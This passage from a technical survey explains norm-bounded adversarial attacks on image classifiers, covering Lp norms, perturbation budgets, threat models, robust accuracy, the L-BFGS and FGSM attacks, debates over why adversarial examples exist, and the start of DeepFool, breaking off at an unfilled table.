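# Norm-bounded adversarial attacks on image classifiers

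## Images, norms and the attacker's problem

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine learning model misclassifies it. In image classification, the alteration can be too small for a person to notice. An adversarial attack is a procedure for finding such inputs. Most attacks on image classifiers are norm-bounded, which means that the attacker must keep the size of the change, measured as a single number called a norm, within a fixed limit.

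The idea of adversarial attacks is older than deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026) traces it to studies of spam filters in the mid-2000s, which showed that slight edits to a message could get it past a filter. Work on attacking image classifiers grew quickly after 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep neural networks.

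Researchers study these attacks for security, and also to learn how a model behaves in the worst case. An attack searches for failures directly, while random testing is likely to miss rare ones. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials. A test of a million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

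### From picture to loss

A digital image is a grid of pixels. A greyscale pixel has one brightness value and a colour pixel has three, for red, green and blue. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. The values, listed in a fixed order, form a vector x with d entries, which is a point in the cube [0, 1]ᵈ. An image from CIFAR-10, a common test set of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, so d = 3,072.

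A classifier is a function that takes this vector and computes one number for each class. These numbers, z₁ to z_C for C classes, are the logits, and the predicted label is the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C))

The results are positive, add up to 1 and keep the order of the logits. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

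Cross-entropy loss measures how badly the model does on an image whose true class is y. It equals −ln p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives to y, so it is close to 0 when p_y is near 1 and grows without limit as p_y falls towards 0. If the true class in the example is the one with logit 2, the loss is 0.41. If an attacker alters the image so that this logit drops to 0.5 while the others stay the same, the true class's probability falls to 0.31, the loss rises to 1.18, and the model predicts the class with logit 1.

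Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, a list of slopes showing how the loss responds to a small change in each parameter. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input image. This gradient, g, has one slope for each brightness value in the image. If a slope is positive, slightly increasing that value raises the loss. A small change δ to the whole image changes the loss by roughly g · δ, the sum of each value's change times its slope. Backpropagation, the algorithm used in training, computes all 3,072 slopes in a single backward pass through the network.

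### Four ways to measure a change

The perturbation δ is the difference between the altered image and the original, entry by entry. For p of 1 or more, its Lp norm is

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δ_d|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the Lp norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and with p = 2 it is the Euclidean length. As p grows, the largest change dominates the sum, and the L∞ norm is the size of that largest change. An L∞ limit therefore lets an attacker alter every entry, as long as none changes by more than the limit. L0 counts the entries that change. It is not strictly a norm, because doubling a perturbation leaves the count the same, but researchers treat it as one.

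For colour images, L0 can count either changed pixels or changed colour values. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count each changed pixel once, however many of its three colour values change. Other researchers count the colour values separately, so the same perturbation can have an L0 size up to three times as large in one paper as in another.

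Two changes to a CIFAR-10 image show how much the norms can differ. One shifts every entry by 8/255, about 3% of the full range (assuming this takes no entry below 0 or above 1). The other turns a single black pixel white.

| Change | L0 in pixels | L0 in entries | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift every entry by 8/255 | 1,024 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| Turn one black pixel white | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |

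The shift and the white pixel are almost the same size in L2, since √3,072 × 8/255 = 1.74 and √3 = 1.73, but they look nothing alike. The shift makes the picture very slightly brighter or, if the signs vary from entry to entry, adds a faint grain. The white pixel is a visible dot in an otherwise unchanged picture. The dot is 32 times larger than the shift in L∞ and 32 times smaller in L1. The L2 size of a perturbation lies between its L∞ size and √d times its L∞ size, a factor of 55 for CIFAR-10, so a limit in one norm only loosely constrains the others.

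### Datasets and usual budgets

The budget, ε, is the largest norm the perturbation may have, and the norm ball is the set of all images within that distance of the original. Most experiments use three datasets. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes; models take them at various resolutions, often 224 × 224 pixels.

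| Dataset | Entries per image | Classes | L1 budget | L2 budget | L∞ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 10 | varies | varies | 0.1 or 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 10 | 12 | 0.5 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 (at 224 × 224) | 1,000 | 40 | 3.0 | 4/255 |

In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) found the MNIST values to be typical. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) still use the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet values as reference points.

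The three CIFAR-10 budgets allow very different changes. An attacker who spreads the change evenly over the image can shift every entry by 8 brightness levels out of 255 under the L∞ budget, about 2.3 under the L2 budget and only 1 under the L1 budget. An attacker who concentrates the change can turn four black pixels white under the L1 budget, but not even one under the L2 or L∞ budget. A model that is robust in one norm may therefore not be robust in another. Scionis and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 model trained on adversarial examples with an L∞ limit. It still classified 66.7% of test images correctly under attack at the L∞ budget and 62.7% at the L2 budget, but only 7.8% at the L1 budget.

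*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust models, takes its widely used perturbation budgets from earlier literature and describes them as small enough that the true label should not change. Risse and colleagues looked for published reasons for the exact values and found none. As a yardstick, they gave the distance between the closest two images of different classes. In a sample of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, this distance is 0.27 in L∞, 3.61 in L2 and 130.77 in L1, so the usual budgets are between a seventh and an eleventh of it. For MNIST the L∞ distance is 0.88, because turning one digit into another nearly always means changing some pixel from almost black to almost white.

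No classifier can be both accurate and robust on all images once the perturbation budget reaches half of these distances, because the point midway between two images with different labels then lies in both norm balls and can receive only one label. Risse and colleagues place the limit at the full distance. Half the distance is about 0.135 for CIFAR-10 and 0.44 for MNIST, and the usual budgets are still within these limits.

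### Two optimisation problems

Attacks within a norm bound solve one of two problems. A fixed-budget attack takes ε as given and looks for the worst image in the norm ball:

maximise loss(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

The last condition keeps the result a valid image, with no value below black or above full brightness. The attacker wants a wrong label and uses the loss as a stand-in because it varies smoothly, which makes its gradient useful. The label has no slope to follow because it stays constant as the image changes, then jumps at the decision boundary, the surface in image space where the predicted class changes.

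Cross-entropy loss is an imperfect stand-in for misclassification. With ten classes, the predicted label must be correct if the loss is below ln 2 ≈ 0.69, because the true class then has more than half the probability, and must be wrong if the loss is above ln 10 ≈ 2.30, because the true class then has less than a tenth. Between these values the label can be either, so an attack can raise the loss considerably without changing the label. Several later attacks differ from their predecessors mainly in the function they use instead of cross-entropy.

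A minimum-norm attack asks instead how little change is enough:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ over δ, subject to argmax_c z_c(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

Here argmax_c z_c denotes the class with the largest logit, so the condition is met only when the predicted label is wrong. The solution lies at the decision boundary, where the model barely prefers the wrong class. A fixed-budget attack need not stop there and tends to produce images that the model misclassifies with more confidence. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) therefore treat the two kinds of attack as different trade-offs between a small perturbation and a confident error.

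Solving either problem helps solve the other. If the smallest adversarial perturbation for an image has norm 0.02, a budget contains an adversarial example exactly when it is at least 0.02. Conversely, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) note in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that one can find the minimum by bisection, repeatedly solving the fixed-budget problem and halving the budget if there is a solution or raising it if there is none.

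Both formulations above are untargeted, because any wrong class counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a class t in advance. The minimum-norm condition becomes argmax_c z_c(x + δ) = t, and the fixed-budget attack minimises loss(x + δ, t), which moves the image towards t rather than away from y. The result depends heavily on t, because some wrong classes are much closer to x than others. Carlini and Wagner therefore report separate results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target. In principle, attacking the easiest target gives the same result as an untargeted attack, and attackers sometimes run a targeted attack against each wrong class and keep the successful image closest to x.

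### What the attacker knows

A norm and a budget cover only what the attacker may change. A full threat model also states the attacker's goal and knowledge. Research on image classifiers distinguishes four levels of access:

- A white-box attack uses the model's parameters, and so its exact gradients.
- A score-based attack sends images to the model and sees the class scores or probabilities that come back.
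- A decision-based, or hard-label, attack sees only the predicted label.
- A transfer attack needs no access to the target at all while it computes the perturbation. The attacker works on another model, the surrogate, and relies on the result fooling the target too.

Attackers with less access to a model usually need more queries. An attacker who sees the model's scores can estimate a slope by comparing the outputs for two nearly identical images, but one who sees only labels usually gets the same label for both. Threat models for query attacks therefore often also limit the number of queries. For white-box attacks, Cinà and colleagues count each forward or backward pass through the model as a query, so 500 ordinary gradient steps use 1,000 queries.

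The white-box setting gives the attacker the model's parameters, which few companies publish for a model they need to protect. Carlini and colleagues defend this setting with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which a system should remain secure even if everything about its design is public. A model that resists every white-box attack also resists attackers who know less, but resisting those attackers does not guarantee that it resists white-box attacks. Carlini and colleagues also ask attackers to respect the stated threat model. If a defence claims robustness to L2 perturbations of up to 1.5, an adversarial example with a small L∞ norm but an L2 norm of 3 is informative but does not refute the claim.

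### Robust accuracy and its curve

Results on individual images can be combined to measure the whole model's robustness. Let d(x) be the size of the perturbation that an attack needs to make the model misclassify image x, with d(x) = 0 if the model already misclassifies the original. The attack success rate at budget ε is the share of test images with d(x) ≤ ε. Robust accuracy is the share that the model still classifies correctly under attack, or one minus the success rate. At ε = 0 it equals ordinary accuracy.

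Papers differ on whether the success rate includes images that the model already misclassified before the attack. If a model has 90% ordinary accuracy and an attack fools it on half of the images it had right, its robust accuracy is 45% under either convention. The success rate is 55% with the original errors included and 50% without them.

Plotting robust accuracy against ε gives the robustness curve, which starts at ordinary accuracy and never rises. Most papers report only one or two points on it. Of 22 papers on adversarial robustness that Risse and colleagues collected from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for a single ε. Comparing models at one ε can be misleading because their curves can cross. When Risse and colleagues compared five small CIFAR-10 networks under L∞ attack, the ranking depended on ε. The table converts their error rates into robust accuracy.

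| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training with a robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularisation for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples generated against it during training, ranks first at a budget of 1/255 and last among the four robust methods at 8/255. These models were weak by later standards, but the rankings of stronger models also change with the budget. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models at a range of L2 budgets, and 17 moved by five places or more.

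Changing the norm can also change how models rank. Risse and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier, switching norms only stretches the curve along the ε axis. The stretch factor depends on the classifier's weights, so the curves of two linear classifiers may cross in L2 but not in L∞. For neural networks, the shape of the curve can change too.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adds a second kind of curve, which plots accuracy against the attack's iterations or queries at a fixed perturbation budget. This curve distinguishes a model whose accuracy drops to zero after 10 iterations from one that takes 100.

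### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Anyone can verify a successful attack by running the classifier on the altered image and measuring the perturbation. A failed attack may mean that the norm ball contains no adversarial example, or only that the search missed one. The distance an attack finds is therefore an upper bound on the true minimum, and robust accuracy measured with attacks is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, so a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is.

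The exact value is out of reach for most models. Croce and colleagues note that computing it for Lp balls is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so the running time of every known exact method grows very quickly with network size in the worst case. On very small networks, exact methods can finish, and their results show how far ordinary attacks are from the true minimum. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) trained an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons and ran a strong gradient-based attack on ten images, once for each of the nine wrong digits. They then used a verification program to search for the smallest L∞ perturbation in each case. The program finished on 38 of the 90 cases, where the attack's perturbations averaged 0.042 and the true minimum averaged 0.038.

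That gap is fairly small on average, but in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% below what the attack had found. The attack had followed the slope into a local minimum, where every small step gives a worse result even though a better solution exists elsewhere. When the researchers nudged the starting image towards the known best solution, the same attack found it, but random nudges did not help much.

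Tjeng and colleagues computed the exact robust accuracy of an MNIST classifier on the full test set at an L∞ budget of 0.1. Their method encodes the network as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints plus on-off variables for neurons that may be active or inactive. For each image, a solver then either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. It found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved that the rest have none within that budget, so the robust accuracy is 95.62%. Across the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks they tested, the solver also found adversarial examples that a strong gradient attack had missed.

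For larger networks, proofs typically give only a lower bound on robust accuracy, often far below the true value, and attacks give the upper bound. Evaluators therefore run several strong attacks and count an image as robust only if all of them fail. Carlini and colleagues also recommend simple checks on the attack. Repeated gradient steps should do better than a single step, and a larger budget should produce more successes. One check that needs no knowledge of the model uses an L∞ budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier must give all these identical images the same label, so on a test set with ten equally common classes, true robust accuracy at that budget cannot exceed 10%. If the measured accuracy is higher, the attack has failed.

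## 2013–2014: L-BFGS and the fast gradient sign method

### Evasion before deep learning

Spammers were altering messages to fool classifiers long before researchers did the same to photographs. A simple spam filter gives every word a weight and blocks a message if the total weight of its words is too high. Spammers responded by misspelling the words that counted against them and adding words common in legitimate mail. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the academic study of these tricks to work on linear filters by Dalvi and colleagues in 2004 and, soon afterwards, by Lowd and Meek.

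*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013; online version 2017) extended the idea to any classifier whose score has a gradient. Its fixed-budget attack takes small steps that lower the score marking an input as malicious. Whenever a step takes the input further from the original than the budget allows, the attack moves it back to the edge of the permitted region and continues from there. The attack keeps going past the decision boundary, because a defender could catch inputs that only just cross it by shifting the threshold slightly.

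Biggio and colleagues mainly tested their attack on malware detection in PDF files. The classifier counted about 100 structural keywords in each file, and the attacker could only add keywords, since deleting them might corrupt the file. An attacker who knew the weights of a linear classifier almost always evaded it with 5 to 10 additions. Small neural networks seemed much more robust only because their score was almost flat far from the decision boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and the search barely moved. The search succeeded far more often once they added a term that drew the file towards known harmless ones.

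### The L-BFGS attack

In the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest L2 change that would make a deep network give an image a chosen wrong label t. This is the targeted minimum-norm problem. Since the label has no slope to follow, they replaced the condition on it with a penalty:

minimise c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t) over δ, subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

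The constant c > 0 sets the weight given to the perturbation's size. They solved this problem with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm that takes better steps than plain gradient descent by using the last few gradients to estimate how the function curves. Their version keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1.

If c is very large, the optimiser changes almost nothing and the label stays the same, while a very small c gives a larger perturbation than the attack needs. The attacker therefore solves the problem for a series of values and looks for the largest c at which the network still outputs t. (Szegedy and colleagues describe a search for the smallest such c, but with c multiplying the size term, smaller values give larger perturbations.) This procedure would find the true minimum if the loss were convex, because the optimiser could not get stuck in a local minimum, but for a neural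 network it gives only an approximation. It is also slow, because each value of c requires a complete optimisation with many gradient computations.

Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel, √(Σδᵢ²/n), which is the L2 norm divided by √n. On AlexNet, an ImageNet network from 2012, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.006508, or less than 2 brightness levels out of 255. For a 224 × 224 image, that is an L2 norm of at most about 2.5, which is within the budget of 3.0 that later became usual. The altered images shown in the paper look unchanged, but AlexNet labels all of them as ostriches.

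"Intriguing properties of neural networks" compared crafted changes with random noise on MNIST. Crafted changes with a distortion of about 0.06 reduced the attacked network's accuracy to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 16 times as large, made the digits hardly legible, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Under noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, still larger than the crafted changes, two small sigmoid networks made no errors.

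The next table gives the average distortion that brought accuracy to 0% for six MNIST models. Weight decay is a penalty on large weights during training.

| Model | Test error | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, light weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium weight decay | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, heavy weight decay | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
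| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Classifier on top of an autoencoder | 1.9% | 0.086 |

The most accurate linear model needed about as much distortion as the networks with hidden layers, so depth alone did not explain the weakness. Heavier weight decay more than doubled the required distortion but also nearly tripled the test error.

Szegedy and colleagues also calculated upper bounds on how much each layer of AlexNet could amplify the difference between two inputs. The bounds for the eight main layers range from 2.75 to 11 and multiply to about 790,000, so a tiny difference between two images could in principle become an enormous one at the output. The real amplification may be far smaller, so these high bounds do not prove that adversarial examples exist close to an image, though low bounds would have ruled them out.

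### The fast gradient sign method

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the long search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It solves the fixed-budget problem approximately, by treating the loss as if it were linear around the image, so that it changes by exactly g · δ, where g is its gradient at x. The attacker wants to make this sum, g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d, as large as possible and may change each entry by at most ε. Each product in the sum involves a single entry of δ, so the attacker can choose the entries one at a time. Where the slope is positive, the best choice is +ε, and where it is negative, −ε. Together these choices give

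δ = ε · sign(g)

and the linearised loss rises by ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|), or ε‖g‖₁. The attacker then clips any value below 0 or above 1. If the loss really is linear, the clipped image is still the best one available, again because the entries do not affect one another. The whole attack takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Every entry with a nonzero slope moves by the full ε, however slight its slope, so the perturbation resembles a faint, even grain.

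Goodfellow and colleagues chose the L∞ norm because cameras and image files discard differences below a certain size, but the same derivation works for any Lp norm. By Hölder's inequality, g · δ is at most ‖g‖_q‖δ‖ₚ, where q is the number for which 1/p + 1/q = 1. The q-norm is called the dual of the p-norm. The largest possible rise in the linearised loss is therefore ε‖g‖_q, and for p between 1 and infinity the step that achieves it is

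δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1)

| Limit on | Best step | Rise in linearised loss |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | ε · sign(g): every entry moves by ε | ε‖g‖₁ |
| L2 | ε · g/‖g‖₂: entries move in proportion to their slopes | ε‖g‖₂ |
| L1 | the whole budget on the entry with the steepest slope | ε · max\|gᵢ\| |

The L1 step needs an adjustment for images because a pixel value can change by at most 1. With a larger budget, the attacker moves the steepest entry as far as possible, then the next steepest, and so on. The 2013 attack on PDF classifiers had already worked this way against a linear classifier with an L1 budget. It kept adding the keyword with the most useful weight until the count reached its upper limit, then started on the next keyword.

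### How small changes add up

A linear model with 3,072 inputs, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, shows why a barely visible change can be enough. Suppose the model computes a score w · x + b and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. With ε = 8/255, a change to one entry shifts the score by at most 0.0003. FGSM matches the sign of each change to its weight, so all the shifts point the same way:

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

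In a two-class model that applies a logistic function to its score, shifting the score by 0.96 is enough to reduce the probability of the correct class from 72% to 50%.

Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether each entry goes up or down by ε. Most of the shifts cancel. The average total is zero, and its standard deviation is

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017

The two perturbations are the same size in every Lp norm, but the crafted one moves the score √3,072 ≈ 55 times as far as the typical random one. Random noise would need an amplitude of about 1.74 to move the score as far, and the full range from black to white is only 1. The ratio is √n for n inputs, so it grows with image size.

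At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, the best L∞ step shifts this model's score by 0.96, the best L2 step by 0.28 and the best L1 step by 0.12.

### What FGSM achieved

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on several kinds of model, including maxout networks and radial basis function (RBF) networks. Each maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions, and each RBF unit responds only to inputs close to a stored point.

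| Model | Dataset | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

On MNIST, an ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the brightness range. Goodfellow and colleagues considered this fair because almost every pixel is either ink or blank paper, and people can still read the altered digits. On CIFAR-10, the network received preprocessed images whose values had a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the ε of 0.1 is not a tenth of the brightness range and is not comparable with today's 8/255.

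Averaging the predictions of several models helped very little against FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks from different random starting points. Examples made against the whole group produced an error rate of 91.1% in the group's averaged predictions, and examples made against just one member still produced 87.9%.

FGSM needs so little computation that it also made large-scale training on adversarial examples practical. Szegedy and colleagues had tried this with L-BFGS and brought a small MNIST network's test error below 1.2%, but the optimisation took too much computation for extensive experiments. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on each clean image and the loss on its FGSM version, which they recomputed as the network changed. This training reduced a maxout network's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, and its error on clean images from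 1.14% to an average of 0.78% over five runs.

Training on random noise of the same maximum size had almost no effect on FGSM error, which was still 86.2% for networks trained with ±ε noise and 90.4% for those trained with uniform noise. Random noise rarely gives the network a difficult input because its effects tend to cancel, as in the linear example.

The 17.9% error rate applies only to FGSM, which tries a single point in each norm ball, so the true error at that budget may be higher. The network's confidence on the examples it still misclassified also remained high, averaging 81.4%. Later researchers trained against attacks that take many gradient steps.

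### Does linearity cause adversarial examples?

Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of such low probability that random sampling would almost never hit one. But the pockets would be scattered so densely that every image had one nearby, just as every real number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. This would explain how a network can do well on a test set and still fail on inputs very close to almost every image in it.

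Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the analogy into a classifier that labels real numbers as positive or negative, correctly when they are irrational and incorrectly when they are rational. It is correct on practically every randomly drawn real number, yet each has misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it. Tanay and Griffin point out that the analogy does not explain why training would produce such a strange rule in a neural network.

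Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the opposite explanation, that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Engineers favour nearly linear components because they are easier to train. The popular ReLU unit, for example, passes on positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero for the rest. If the whole network is close to linear, many tiny changes add up as they do in the example with 3,072 inputs. The success of such a simple attack supported this view, as did the low confidence of the much less linear RBF network when it was wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues also followed one MNIST digit along the FGSM direction. The logits changed in nearly straight segments, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε, which does not fit the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. Linearity could also explain why an adversarial example made for one model often fools another.

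Recent measurements are strong evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 CIFAR-10 test images and searched for the closest point on the decision boundary in up to 50 successive directions, each at right angles to the earlier ones. They also measured the distance along random combinations of these directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, and for a normally trained network, even the fiftieth perturbation was hard to see. The results for random combinations include only those where the boundary lay within the valid pixel range, at least 40% of them for that network. Even so, the boundary is close to each image over a broad, continuous region.

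Ruling out isolated pockets does not show that linearity is the cause. Tanay and Griffin objected that the score also grows with the number of pixels, so a large shift in the score may still be small relative to the score. They trained linear classifiers to separate 3s from 7s, one on 28 × 28 images and one on the same images enlarged to 200 × 200. Both had an error of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the test digits took an L2 perturbation of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one, which is about the same change per pixel and looks equally strong to a person.

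This test is limited because enlarging a picture mostly repeats information it already contains, so the score and the shift grow together. If the weights are random, the contributions to the score largely cancel and it grows only as √n, while the worst-case L∞ shift grows as n. High dimension therefore makes some linear models more fragile, but not all.

Tanay and Griffin also showed that linearity alone is not sufficient to produce adversarial examples, by building a problem on which a linear classifier has none. Each image is 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and solid black or solid white in the right half. A linear classifier learns to give the left half almost no weight and to weight all the pixels in the right half equally. To change the classifier's answer, an attacker has to turn the right half grey and then towards the other colour, so a person would also see the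 image change class.

Their own explanation is that the decision boundary is tilted. Natural images occupy only a small part of the space of possible images. A boundary can separate them well and still pass very close to them in directions along which they hardly vary. The tilt doesn't reduce the classifier's accuracy, but it allows a small step in one of those directions to cross the boundary.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the linear assumption directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its logits are exactly linear until some unit switches on or off, and then they follow a new slope. The ExactLine algorithm finds every point where the slope changes along a straight line between two images. It works layer by layer, splitting the line wherever a unit's input passes through zero.

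Sotoudeh and Thakur applied ExactLine to lines between test images and their FGSM versions. The lines crossed many linear pieces, whereas under the strict linear assumption each would lie within one. In one set of normally trained networks, lines in the FGSM direction crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance as lines in a random direction.

Counting pieces could overstate the problem, because neighbouring pieces may have almost the same slope. Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledged that the linear explanation requires only a roughly constant gradient, so they also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line. The average difference was more than 250%. A linear approximation taken at the original image therefore describes the network poorly, even over the short distance that FGSM covers.

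FGSM can still work when the linear approximation is poor. In the example with 3,072 inputs, suppose the attacker gets only 60% of the signs right. The score still shifts by about 0.19, which is a fifth of the maximum but 11 times the typical effect of random noise. The success of FGSM is therefore weaker evidence for linearity than it first appeared. By the same reasoning, the ExactLine results do not refute the more modest claim that many small changes can add up in a high-dimensional input. A gradient that grows along the line without changing direction could also produce a difference of 250% and still leave FGSM pointing in the right direction.

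Robust networks do not fit the idea that networks are "too linear" either. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that networks trained for robustness crossed up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance, and Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training flattens the decision boundary. These findings may be compatible with FGSM because, by the dual-norm formula, an L∞ attack can raise a linear loss by at most ε‖g‖₁, so a network can be very linear and still robust if its slopes are small.

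Theoretical work gives the linear view some support, at least for untrained networks. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied two-class convolutional networks with random weights and proved that a single gradient step usually flips the answer. The step has an L2 length of order ‖x‖/√d, which is essentially the shortest possible. The output at the original image is probably no larger than some constant a, the gradient there probably has length at least C, and the gradient probably changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Moving that distance against the gradient therefore lowers a positive output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the output changes sign. The proof requires a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions, so it does not cover ReLU. It shows that near-linear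 behaviour can produce adversarial examples without training, but training may change how a network behaves.

Researchers still do not agree on the cause of adversarial examples. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports controlled experiments that support the linear explanation, while *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) finds no universally accepted hypothesis. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) calls the question open. The linear explanation nonetheless remains standard background, as in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026).

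Ilyas and colleagues proposed an influential alternative explanation in 2019, in which networks learn patterns that do predict the label but that small perturbations can easily reverse. As evidence, the 2024 paper describes their experiment in which a model trained only on adversarial examples, with the wrong labels those examples had produced, still did well on ordinary test images. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that are useful for classifying real images.

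Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2021), in *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks*, look instead at how a model approaches the correct classifier. As training data increase, a model can become correct almost everywhere while large errors remain at a few places. In their example, a degree-30 polynomial classifier trained on evenly spaced points keeps swinging to the wrong side between some of them, even with many points. The swings subside when the points are closer together near the ends. They concede that their account does not explain why adversarial examples carry over between different kinds of network.

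Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the set of images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network reached that confidence, then estimated how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 directions, compared with about 10 for natural photographs of a class by the same measure. If a class fills nearly all of image space, every image is likely to be close to it. In a simplified model with ellipsoids, the squared distance from a random point to such a region fell from about 500 to about 50 as the region's dimension rose. The final L2 distance is still about 7, or 14 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, so the model shows the trend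 but not why tiny perturbations work. Across 18 real networks, robust accuracy was higher where the class regions had fewer dimensions, which fits the theory but does not establish which of the two causes the other.

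## 2015–2016: DeepFool and the nearest decision boundary

FGSM tests whether a perturbation of a fixed size is enough to change the classifier's prediction. If it succeeds, the attacker learns that the decision boundary lies within that distance of the image, but not how close it is. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) estimates the distance to the boundary. The L-BFGS attack had already addressed this minimum-norm problem, but it took seconds per image even on small networks, while DeepFool takes a fraction of a second. Moosavi-Dezfooli et al. intended DeepFool mainly as a way to measure a network's robustness, which they defined as the average of ‖δ‖₂/‖x‖₂, where δ is the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction for image x.

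### The distance to a flat boundary

A linear classifier with two classes computes a score f(x) = w · x + b and chooses the class by its sign. Its decision boundary is the hyperplane where f(x) = 0, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the image space. A perturbation δ changes the score by w · δ, so an attacker who wants to reach the boundary needs w · δ = −f(x). As with the L2 version of the FGSM step, the most efficient direction is along the gradient, here w, so the shortest route meets the boundary at right angles:

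δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

Its length is |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂, the score divided by the steepness of its slope.

With several classes, the predicted class y has one such boundary with each other class k. Let the gap be z_y − z_k, and let v_k be the gradient of z_k minus the gradient of z_y. The gap closes at a rate of at most ‖v_k‖₂ per unit of distance, so the boundary with class k is gap / ‖v_k‖₂ away. DeepFool computes this distance for every k, picks the class with the smallest, and moves the image by gap · v_k / ‖v_k‖₂². For a linear classifier, the distance and the step are exact.

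Suppose an input has two entries and the predicted class has two rivals, A and B.

| Rival | Gap | Gradient difference | L2 distance | L∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
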